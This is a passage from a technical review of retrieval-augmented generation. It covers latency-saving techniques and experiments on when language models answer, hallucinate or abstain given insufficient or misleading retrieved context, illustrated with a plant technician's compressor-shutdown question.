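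The lighter reranker in the newspaper archive also saves time, but Konstantinidis and colleagues report that it ranks passages somewhat less well than BGE. They still considered reranking worthwhile. In their comparison of methods, reranking raised the answer-correctness score from 62.6% to 65.9% when the system retrieved ten passages. Most of that score came from the judgment of GPT-4o-mini, the language model that had also written the answers. Using fewer passages, fewer sources or a lighter reranker shortens both the time to first token and the total time.

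### Starting the search early

Some systems have a model rewrite the question before the search, for example to turn "How do I shut down compressor 3?" into the terms the manual uses. The search normally cannot start until the rewriting finishes. Lin and colleagues use the waiting time for what they call lookahead retrieval.

While the model rewrites the question, the system uses the original wording to predict which clusters of the index the search will need, and copies them from main memory to the GPU. Once the rewritten question is ready, the GPU searches these clusters, the CPU searches any that the prediction missed, and the system combines the results. Since the method still searches every cluster it would otherwise have searched, it should not reduce accuracy.

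The prediction works because rewriting usually preserves the meaning. In pipelines that rewrote the question or searched repeatedly, between 62% and 92% of the clusters needed were among the 256 nearest to the earlier wording. On a desktop GPU with 24 GB, answers to single questions came about 1.5 times as fast with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.3 times as fast with an 8-billion-parameter one. The paper also reports 1.98 times the throughput (questions answered per second) for batches of eight on an H100, which does not mean that a single answer arrives in half the time.

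Lookahead retrieval shortens both the total time and the wait for the first token, but it only helps when it can run alongside other model work, such as query rewriting or an earlier round of an iterative search. A single-shot system that searches for the technician's exact words gains almost nothing from it.

### Reusing earlier prefill

In the commercial system that answers from software manuals, Agarwal and colleagues found that 5% of the chunks appeared in 60% of the requests. Each time a chunk reappeared, the model repeated the prefill calculations for it.

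During prefill, the model calculates numbers for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use in attention. A system can store these numbers for a chunk and load them when it retrieves the chunk again. But they depend on the text that came before the chunk in the prompt. If the model first processed the page on compressor 3 after a page on lubrication, and the page now follows one on electrical isolation, the stored numbers differ from those the model would now calculate.

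The safest solution is to reuse stored values only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text, but only 8% of production requests met that condition. When Agarwal and colleagues combined stored values for five chunks from five different requests without recalculating any of them, the answer score fell by 50%. Their system checks how strongly each stored chunk depended on its former neighbors, recalculates the tokens that depended on them most and reuses the rest. With 30% of the tokens recalculated, responses came about twice as fast as with exact-match reuse, but the answers kept only 90% of their original ROUGE score on average.

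Stored numbers save time only if the system can load them quickly enough. For a 32,000-token prompt and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they take up 4 GB. Sanovar and Taneja tested another method of this kind, CacheBlend, on a server with H200 GPUs. At this prompt length, it was slower than calculating everything afresh because it had to read the data from disk, and it lost 68% of the original accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, it was faster than full calculation but still lost 56%.

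Kang, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *MemLLM*, found that using stored numbers made answers 2.1 times as fast on servers with fast storage. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for use in devices, it cut the speed to less than 0.58 times the original, and reading from storage took up 80% of the total time. They propose a storage drive that does the attention calculations itself, and estimate that it would make answers about four times as fast. The estimate is based on a prototype chip and a simulated drive, so the drive is not yet an option for a plant.

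Sanovar and Taneja avoid storing keys and values. Their method, selective prefill, processes each document once in advance and records only where attention is strong, meaning which tokens matter most to which others. When a question arrives, the model calculates attention between document tokens only at those places, but calculates it in full for the question. This works because the places mostly stay the same when a document appears beside different documents. The advance pass identified 94% of the strong connections within documents and 80% of those between documents. The record is up to 24,000 times smaller than the stored keys and values would be.

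Selective prefill produced the first token up to 1.71 times as fast at a prompt length of 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by 1% on average. The largest drop, 7%, was on a set of questions that require information from several documents. The shutdown question also requires this if the procedure refers to a second manual.

Both approaches speed up prefill without changing the decode calculations, so they reduce the total response time by a smaller percentage than the time to first token. Making prefill 1.71 times as fast shortens the total by 23% if prefill takes 55% of it, as in the commercial manuals system, and by 9% if prefill takes 22%, as in ordinary chat. With only four short chunks in the prompt, selective prefill would make no noticeable difference.

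### Showing the answer while the model writes it

Streaming displays each token as soon as the model produces it. The lighter reranker and streaming cut the archive's response time to about 1.3 seconds. Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that streaming hardly changes the total generation time. It only lets people start reading earlier, which suits a historian browsing old newspapers.

Streaming suits a shutdown procedure less well, because the technician may begin step 1 before the model has produced the warning about residual pressure in the last line. Streaming also conflicts with any check that needs the complete answer. If a verifier (another program or model that compares the answer with the retrieved text) finds a mistake in step 2, the technician may already have carried out that step. A plant could have the system check the whole answer before displaying it, but then streaming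 saves no time.

### What averages leave out

Nearly all the figures above are averages, so they can't show whether a system would meet a hard deadline. The Jetson Orin Nano measurements are an exception. They include the 95th percentile, which shows how far slow searches can lag behind the typical one but still leaves out the slowest 5% of searches.

Some acceleration methods lower the average response time without speeding up the slowest cases. Stored keys and values work best for passages that people request often, but an emergency is more likely to involve a page that nobody has opened for months. Suppose 90% of questions use stored passages and take 1 second, and the other 10% take 4 seconds. The average is 1.3 seconds, but one answer in ten misses a three-second deadline, and these may be the urgent ones.

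Lookahead retrieval has a similar but smaller weakness. In one of the six pipelines, on the desktop GPU with the 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction found fewer than 5% of the necessary clusters for 3 to 14 of 1,024 questions, depending on the dataset. These questions gained little from the copied clusters. They make up at most 1.4% of the total, which hardly affects an average but matters if 99% of answers have to arrive on time.

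Test procedures can also exclude slow answers. The *RAGMark* tests ran five warm-up questions first and did not count them. This is reasonable for comparing designs, since the first question after a start often waits while the computer loads a model or an index. But a plant's system may sit unused all night, and the first question in the morning may be about an overheating compressor. The plant should measure the delay in that case separately, as well as the delay when many people ask at once, and record the time until the complete answer appears on the screen.

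### Checks that disappear under load

An overloaded system can keep its response times short by doing less work for each question, such as by putting less context in the prompt or switching off the verifier. The verifier is an obvious choice because it is slow. In the previous section's example, three extra model calls added about ten seconds.

Such shortcuts are hard to notice because response times look normal and the answer on the technician's screen looks the same as one that passed every check. An accuracy of 95%, measured on a quiet day with the full system, is weak evidence of the reduced version's accuracy. If a shorter context leaves out the passage about residual pressure, the system may give an incomplete procedure while several people are relying on it.

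A source that goes offline can have the same effect. Dhasade and colleagues describe it as an advantage that their system skips an unavailable source and continues with the others. That is useful for general questions, but if the manual for compressor 3 is on the missing server, the system may answer from the wrong manual, and the technician cannot tell unless the screen shows which source is missing.

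A plant can decide in advance which steps the system may skip and test each reduced version as a separate product. The system should also show which checks an answer has passed. When there is no time for the necessary checks, it can display the retrieved page without a generated answer. In the tests on two A100s, finding the passages took less than 35 milliseconds, so the technician could see the page long before the model finished writing.

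## An experiment on what models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer

When the page on compressor 3 is missing from the collection, the model has to answer from whatever the search returned or decline. To study what models do in this position, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information for an answer. They then compared how often each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined in the two groups. The final version of their paper dates from April 2025, but the models they tested all came out between May and August 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the method works with any model.

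### Relevant text can still be insufficient

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the researchers, give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The web's "Page Not Found" error code is supposedly named after room 404 at a famous laboratory, and the question is which laboratory. One passage explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because someone mistyped the address or moved the page. It is about the right subject but doesn't name a laboratory. Another passage places room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, so only that passage is sufficient.

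Formally, a context *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to the question at all, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a location.

A system can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, so it can do so while the technician waits. But the definition allows *A′* to be false. The passage about CERN would be sufficient even if the story of the room were a myth. A superseded edition of the shutdown procedure is also sufficient, so a sufficiency check can detect a missing page but not an outdated one.

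The model may combine facts from the context, but it may not add connections that the context lacks. A context that only gives Bob's mother's birthplace as New York doesn't establish that Bob was born there. It would be sufficient if it also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. In the plant, a page listing compressor 3 as a certain model, together with the shutdown procedure for that model, would be sufficient. The procedure for compressor 2 would be sufficient only if the context showed that it covers both machines, however similar they look.

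Ambiguous text is sufficient only if it includes something that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

### Using a model to judge the context

Joren and colleagues needed labels for more than a thousand questions, so they had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produce them. They gave it the definition and one worked example, and instructed it to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, answer each one from the context, and only then decide whether the context was sufficient.

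The researchers tested this automatic rater against human labels for 115 pairs of questions and contexts from public question sets. They made the cases hard by adding closely related text that didn't contain the answer. Gemini agreed with the human labels on all but 8 pairs, or 93% of the time. With so few cases, its true accuracy on questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, agreement fell to 87%.

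The researchers also tried FLAMe, a smaller, 24-billion-parameter model built for rating text. It reached 88%, but its errors were more dangerous. The reported precision and recall imply that it labeled about 10 of the roughly 50 insufficient contexts as sufficient, compared with about 4 for Gemini. FLAMe can take only short inputs, so the researchers split the context into 1,600-token pieces and counted the whole as sufficient if any piece was. This method can miss an answer that depends on two pieces, such as a shutdown procedure in one and the valve diagram it refers to in the other.

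Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the context agreed with the human labels 81% of the time. This is surprisingly good for such a crude method, but a live system can't use it because it doesn't already have the answer the technician is asking for.

### Three sets of questions

The main experiment used 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from Musique and HotPotQA, many of which require facts from several passages. For context, FreshQA supplies links to hand-picked web pages, and Musique supplies 20 passages with each question. For HotPotQA, the researchers retrieved five passages from Wikipedia. They cut every context off at 6,000 tokens.

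The rater labeled 77% of the FreshQA contexts as sufficient to answer the question, but only about 44% of the HotPotQA contexts and 45% of the Musique contexts. The share of sufficient contexts rose modestly when the context limit increased from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and raising it to 10,000 made practically no further difference.

A language model also graded the answers that a simple text match could not settle. Its instructions let it grade an answer "acceptable" if the answer was partially correct or contained the main idea, and the researchers apparently counted such answers as correct. Counting partial answers as correct is reasonable for a film actor's name but not for a shutdown procedure.

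With sufficient context, the three large models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) answered 67% to 89% of the questions correctly, across models and datasets. With insufficient context, they answered 35% to 62% correctly according to the paper's summary, but 33% to 61% according to its detailed results. Some of the gap may come from the questions themselves, because a question whose answer is hard to retrieve may also be harder to answer. The researchers sorted questions that already had different contexts, rather than removing the answer from a good context as Rossi and colleagues did with the ship manuals.

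### Fewer abstentions with retrieval

Models abstained less when they had retrieved text. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident, although DeclineCraft, an experiment in the next section, found what looks like the opposite.

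Fewer abstentions are not necessarily a bad sign. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without retrieval has good reason to decline questions about recent events. The detailed results imply that Gemini answered about 78% of the FreshQA questions correctly with retrieval, so it got most of the questions it no longer declined right.

The figure for Claude is harder to interpret. The researchers don't name the dataset, and 52% can't be the abstention rate across all the questions in any of the three. Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA, 55% of Musique and 51% of HotPotQA correctly with retrieval, which leaves less than 52% for abstentions and wrong answers together. It could be the rate for the insufficient cases alone, but then the two percentages would describe different sets of questions.

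A smaller set of results avoids the rater's errors, because it uses the cases that people had labeled, 63 with sufficient and 52 with insufficient context:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
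| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

According to the paper's introduction, models with insufficient context tend to hallucinate more than they abstain. In this table, every model abstained more often than it was wrong, so the tendency evidently depends on the questions. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to two in five of the questions it should have declined.

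The left half of the table shows that four of the five models were wrong at least 12% of the time even when the context was sufficient, so the search doesn't explain every error. When the researchers examined such errors in the main experiment, they found that the model sometimes failed to combine facts or do arithmetic correctly. In other cases, the source contradicted the reference answer. The researchers often could not determine the cause.

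### Correct answers from insufficient text

A model can sometimes answer correctly even when its context doesn't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues think that in most of these cases the model learned the answer in training. GPT-4o could answer 48% of the HotPotQA questions without any context. But some correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without context.

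Some of these were lucky guesses. A model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, and nearly as good a chance when asked which of two bands has more members. It may also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.

In other cases, the context contained only part of the answer, and the model had to fill in the rest. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described the game and mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. For another question, the context listed only the actresses in a film, so the model had to supply an actress's role in a television series from its own training.

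The rater also made mistakes, but probably too few to explain much. Of the 53 human-labeled contexts it rated insufficient, about 4 were sufficient.

In the plant, a model can rely less on what it learned in training, because it has probably never seen the private manuals. The human-labeled cases may be the better comparison, since the researchers chose them partly because their answers depend on the context. The models were right in only 8% to 23% of those cases. A technician also can't tell from the screen whether a guess about a valve is correct.

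### The increase from 10.2% to 66.1%

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, the smallest model in the main experiment, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Other writers have used these figures to measure the harm bad retrieval does. For example, tianpan.co's *RAG's Dirty Secret* (2026) cites them as evidence that insufficient context causes confident errors.

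The two figures cover different sets of questions, because the paper's results without retrieval are for a whole dataset and its results for insufficient context are for only part of one. The dataset behind the figures is not identified in the post or the paper's text, but only Musique fits both. In Musique, 10.2% is 51 of the 500 questions, and 66.1% is 183 of the 277 with insufficient context.

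This mismatch can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if all 51 closed-book errors were among those 277 questions, Gemma's error rate on them would still have risen from 18.4% to 66.1%.

The prompts are a bigger problem. When Gemma had a context, its instructions were to write an accurate answer from the search results and end with "The answer is:". They didn't include the option of saying "I don't know". The paper doesn't print the prompt Gemma received without a context. If that prompt included a way to decline, or an instruction to use search results that weren't there, Gemma would have abstained more for reasons unrelated to the quality of the retrieved text.

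Even when the long Musique contexts contained the answer, Gemma got only 23% of the questions right, compared with 83% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It got 64% right on HotPotQA with sufficient context, and Joren and colleagues attribute the difference to HotPotQA's shorter contexts. Some of the 183 wrong answers may therefore have come from the amount of text rather than the missing information. On the human-labeled cases, Gemma was wrong 34.6% of the time with insufficient context, about half the quoted rate.

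The paper's one comparison with matched instructions used Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, which was told both with and without retrieval to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Retrieval reduced wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA. These results combine sufficient and insufficient contexts, so wrong answers may still have increased where the context was insufficient.

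The 66.1% is still a valid measure of how often Gemma was wrong on those 277 questions, and that error rate would be alarming in any plant. But the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the retrieved text, so it can't show whether the plant would be safer without retrieval. To find out, someone would have to ask a model the same questions twice with equivalent instructions, once with no context and once with insufficient context.

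### Deciding whether to show an answer

Abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would be a simple safeguard, but it would discard many correct answers, according to slides by Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sufficient Context*. On Musique, GPT-4o answered 61% of the insufficient cases correctly, and the rule would have suppressed all of those answers, about 170 in total.

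Their alternative, selective generation, combines two signals. One is the sufficiency label *s*, which is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient. The other is the model's own confidence in its answer, *c*, between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into one probability, estimates how likely the answer is to be right:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ · *c* + *b*₂ · *s*)))

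The weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from earlier questions whose answers someone has graded. The system shows the answer if *p* is above a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise.

Suppose, with invented weights, that *b*₀ is −2, *b*₁ is 3 and *b*₂ is 1.5, and that the model is 80% confident in its answer about compressor 3. Then *p* is 0.87 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it is not. At a threshold of 0.80, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the technician sees the answer only if the context is sufficient.

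Joren and colleagues found that this method improved selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with a threshold on confidence alone. On HotPotQA, Gemini gained more than 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions, which would be roughly 18 fewer wrong answers among 350. Gemma gained over 10 points on the same dataset when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On Musique, where Gemma was rarely right, the fitted weight of the sufficiency label was zero and selective accuracy did not improve.

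The objection to the simple rule is weaker in safety-critical use. In the human-labeled cases, GPT-4o was right on 60% of the questions it answered from insufficient context, and the other models were right on 19% to 29%. These rates are all below the threshold of 0.80, so a system that couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones should have declined to answer all of these questions. With sufficient context, every model except Gemma was above the threshold and Claude reached 96%, but no model would have met a threshold of 0.99.

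A plant would also have to fit the weights on its own graded questions, because weights fitted on questions about films and bands may be wrong for questions about compressors.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Training the model to abstain would avoid the extra checks. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 training questions with retrieved text from each of two datasets. One version of the training data kept every reference answer. A second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". A third also replaced 400 answers, but only where the context was insufficient.

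| Mistral 7B with retrieval | Musique: correct | Musique: abstained | Musique: wrong | HotPotQA: correct | HotPotQA: abstained | HotPotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 random "I don't know" | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 "I don't know" on insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

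Every trained version abstained less and hallucinated more than the untrained model. Including "I don't know" examples made the model abstain slightly more often than training on reference answers alone, but not enough to match the untrained model.

The mix of training examples probably explains much of this. About 56% of the HotPotQA contexts in the training portion of the dataset were insufficient, or roughly 1,120 out of 2,000. Even in the third version, only 400 of these had "I don't know" as the answer. The other 720 or so had a definite answer, so the training rewarded answering from insufficient text more often than declining.

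The way the researchers chose the final model may have added to the problem. Training was unstable, and they kept the saved version that gave the most correct answers. An abstention never counts as a correct answer, so this favored versions that guessed. According to the slides, fine-tuning "does not really work", but the evidence comes from one small model trained with one share of "I don't know" examples. A fairer test would label every example with insufficient context "I don't know" and penalize wrong answers when choosing the final model.

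### How long the checks take

Selective generation needs extra model calls, and how many depends mainly on how the system measures confidence. For the large commercial models, the researchers used one call to get both the answer and the confidence measure, by asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models such as Gemma, they sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. The paper is unclear about whether the five checks were for each question or for each of the 20 samples, so the total is either 25 or 120 calls.

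The rater adds at least one more. The technician's four short chunks fit into a single piece for FLAMe, while the 6,000-token contexts in the experiment needed four pieces and so four calls. Using the timing equation from the Persian question-answering system, with 1,500 tokens per call and every call in sequence, the technician would wait approximately this long:

| Method | Model calls | Estimated wait |
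|---|---|---|
| Answer without checks | 1 | 4.3 s |
| Answer with stated confidence, plus rater | 2 | 7.6 s |
| 20 samples and 5 checks, plus rater | 26 | 87 s |
| 20 samples and 100 checks, plus rater | 121 | 400 s |

Only the first two rows meet a ten-second deadline. A plant with enough hardware could greatly shorten the wait by running the 20 samples in parallel, then the checks in parallel. But if each of the 26 calls is independently slow 1% of the time, 23% of questions will have at least one slow call.

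The rater needs only the question and the context, so it can also run while the model writes its answer. This adds no delay if the rater finishes first. FLAMe may well finish first, but it mistakes insufficient context for sufficient context more often than Gemini does. Gemini's prompt makes it write out its reasoning before the label, which could take longer than writing the answer. With either rater, the answer can't be streamed until the label is ready.

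Rashtchian and Juan suggest running the sufficiency check before generation and, as another option, retrieving more text. By the same estimate, one search, one check and one answer take 7.6 seconds. A second check alone would add 3.3 seconds, so a ten-second deadline leaves no time to check the results of another search. If the first check finds that the retrieved pages do not cover compressor 3, the system could still report this after about 4.3 seconds, leaving the technician more than five seconds to turn to the card on the machine.

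## Later experiments with unanswerable questions and more complex pipelines

Every question in the sufficient-context experiment had an answer, so a model could sometimes fill gaps in the retrieved text from its training. People at a plant also ask questions that neither the model nor the documents can answer, such as one about a valve fitted last month whose manual nobody has loaded. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from such questions using the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding new items.

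### Copper horse armor

The researchers took the game's public wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and split its 2,642 pages into 11,612 chunks, the only text the tested systems could search. These pages contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 questions were unanswerable because they relied on facts from pages created later. A language model wrote all the questions, a second model checked them against the older pages, and the researchers reviewed the unanswerable ones by hand.

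Each question opens with a short scene. In one, a player riding a horse across the plains asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but the item's page dates from July 2025, and the search returns text about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor instead. Given this text, Gemma 4 31B abstained, with the explanation that the text listed only the other materials. Qwen3 32B, in a thinking mode that writes out its reasoning first, answered 0 points on the grounds that copper horse armor was not a recognized item. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without retrieval, hallucinated a value of 8.

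Thakur and colleagues count only the first response as a correct abstention. They call the second a premise denial, because it states that something in the question does not exist when the model only lacks a record of it. A technician standing in front of the new valve would notice a claim that it does not exist, but she might well believe an invented pressure limit. Software that acts on the answer could fail to detect either mistake.

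The researchers also asked the 300 questions without retrieval to check whether any model had learned the newer pages in training. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 20% correct, although its training data ends in June 2024, before any of those pages existed. Its correct answers were probably guesses based on the game's older rules.

### One search and several

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. With single-shot retrieval, the model received five chunks. With iterative retrieval, it judged whether those chunks were enough and could request up to two more rounds of searching.

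| Average over 40 configurations | No retrieval | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none. Compared with one search, letting the model search again lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and raised it in none.

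Over the benchmark's 1,000 questions, the additional rounds gained about 6 correct answers and lost 30 correct abstentions, of which about 19 became invented answers and 11 became premise denials. In a plant where only 3% of questions have no answer, the same percentages would mean about 8 more correct answers and 3 fewer correct abstentions per 1,000 questions. The value of the extra searches would then depend on the penalty for a wrong answer.

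In one example, more searching misled GPT-OSS 120B. The model was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. It abstained after one search, but after further searches it found the page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same creature. In the same way, a system that keeps searching for compressor 3 could answer with information about compressor 2.

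The amount of retrieved text may explain part of the decline. Across 11 models, a single search that returned ten chunks instead of five lowered the average abstention rate from 56.8% to 51.7%, and iterative retrieval lowered it to 44.9%. But iterative retrieval also changes the search queries and adds a step in which the model assesses its own context, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

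Adding query rewriting and reranking had a similar effect, even though the model still received only five chunks. Correct abstention fell in all 12 models tested, from 54.7% to 49.8% on average, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. The evidence for any one model is weak, since only 3 of 60 comparisons between the default search and the alternatives were statistically significant. Plain keyword search gave the highest abstention rate, 59.4%, but less accurate answers. When no answer exists, a better search may also find passages that look more like one.

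Larger open models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. With one search, the correct abstention rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered abstention by an average of 14 percentage points, often because models denied the question's premise instead. With one search, thinking raised abstention in some models and lowered it in others, and the average hardly changed.

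### Why retrieval seems both to raise and to lower abstention

In the earlier experiment by Joren and colleagues, retrieval made models abstain less. DeclineCraft used a different kind of question, which may explain why its results seem to contradict this finding.

All the questions in the earlier experiment had answers, which retrieval often supplied. Retrieval also reduced the share of DeclineCraft's answerable questions that models declined, from 9.4% to 2.7%. In 33 of the 40 configurations, retrieval made the model decline more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones.

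The prompts also differed. DeclineCraft told models to refuse if they lacked the answer, both with and without retrieval. In the earlier experiment, the instructions Gemma received with retrieved text did not include an option to decline.

Differences in models and scoring explain less of the gap between the two experiments. No model appears in both, but model age is an unlikely cause, because Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, rose from 17.7% to 73.7% correct abstention in DeclineCraft. DeclineCraft also scores premise denials as failures. If they counted as abstentions, the average abstention rate would still rise from 49.5% to 70.2% with one search.

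However, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search can reduce abstention even on unanswerable questions. They define "over-searching" as continuing to search after more searches can no longer improve the response. Nine models answered 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, both without search and with up to ten searches. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

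The drop in abstention is smaller than it looks, because the results for the individual models average 53.6% without search, not 54.7%. Most of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search had a clearer effect on computing cost per correct response, which doubled by the researchers' measure. When they let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about 7 searches, while its abstention rate kept falling.

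The unanswerable questions in this test included who won the 2030 football World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay and what the capital of "Georgia" is, which could mean the country or the US state. A model can recognize the problem from the question alone, so a search adds little except text that resembles an answer. The question about copper horse armor looks ordinary, and the problem becomes clear only when the retrieved text lists four other materials.

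One possible explanation fits all three experiments. Retrieval makes a model more likely to abstain when its instructions allow this and the passages make it clear that an answer is missing. It makes the model more likely to answer when the passages seem to contain an answer, whether or not they do, and further searches bring in more such passages. Xie and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they sorted the unanswerable questions by the evidence the search had returned. Models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the evidence seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of it indicated that the question had no answer. A direct test would put both sets of questions to the same models with the same prompts.

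If this reading is right, a page that lists shutdown steps for compressors 1, 2 and 4 would help a model detect that compressor 3 is missing. A page of steps that doesn't name its machine would make the gap harder to detect. The plant could also load a notice that no procedure for compressor 3 is on file. When Xie and colleagues added documents of this kind to a large collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search rarely ranked them high enough. Telling models that declining was acceptable raised abstention by 10 points but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

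### When the text is sufficient but wrong

Instructions to abstain work less well when the retrieved text contains a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with different passages. In the "missing" version, none of the five passages contained the answer. In the "misleading" version, one passage had the correct name, date or number replaced by a plausible wrong one. For a question about who sang a certain song, the edited passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn and was otherwise unchanged.

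The models had instructions to abstain if the context held too little information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 14% to 74% across models and datasets, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about the context first only lowered the average share of questions they answered from 41.6% to 37.8%. In a sense they were following their instructions, since a misleading passage, like a superseded manual, does contain enough information for an answer, even if that answer is wrong.

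Setiawan also tested a system that compared each answer with the model's closed-book answer and abstained if they conflicted. This cut the rate of answers to misleading questions to 13.3%. But when the passages were correct and complete, the share of questions answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. The check rejected half of the questions that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. A less strict version used a separate program to look for contradictions between the passages and the closed-book answer. With this version, the system answered 14.0% of the misleading questions and 54.7% of those with good passages.

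Neither version would help much with private manuals, because both depend on what the model learned in training. On one dataset, where one model could not confidently answer 95% of the questions without retrieved documents, the comparison reduced misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%. The plant would do better to remove old editions from the collection and show the edition date beside each answer.

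### When the documents cover part of the question

A technician may ask how to shut down compressor 3, how long to wait and whether she needs a second person present, when the manual answers only the first two questions. Most tests give the whole response a single score, so they can't show that a model answered two parts well and made up the third.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a pilot study of 30 cases about immigration, university admission and software, scored each part separately. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on each case. Given the reference material without instructions for using it, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90%, respectively, of the parts the material did not cover. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when one sentence was added instructing the models to answer only from the material and say which parts it did not cover.

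A subtler error remained, in which a model made a statement stronger than its source. "Most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified requirement of 6.5 on an English test. The same error in a shutdown procedure could change "the pressure usually falls within ten minutes" to "the pressure falls within ten minutes", and the technician might open the valve without checking the gauge.

It is hard to tell how common this error is. Under the stricter instruction, 2% and 8% of the covered parts contained an added or strengthened claim when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but 17% and 19% did when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the same responses. In a blind check of 30 parts, Mohammadi's own labels agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. The large effect of the instruction is convincing even in a small pilot, but the rate of strengthened claims is not reliable enough to use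 in a safety calculation.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, distinguished these failures by examining the reasoning that models write before their answers. Their questions lacked a necessary premise, such as a quantity in a mathematics problem or a detail in a medical case. The test did not involve retrieval.

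| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained once noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, after training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
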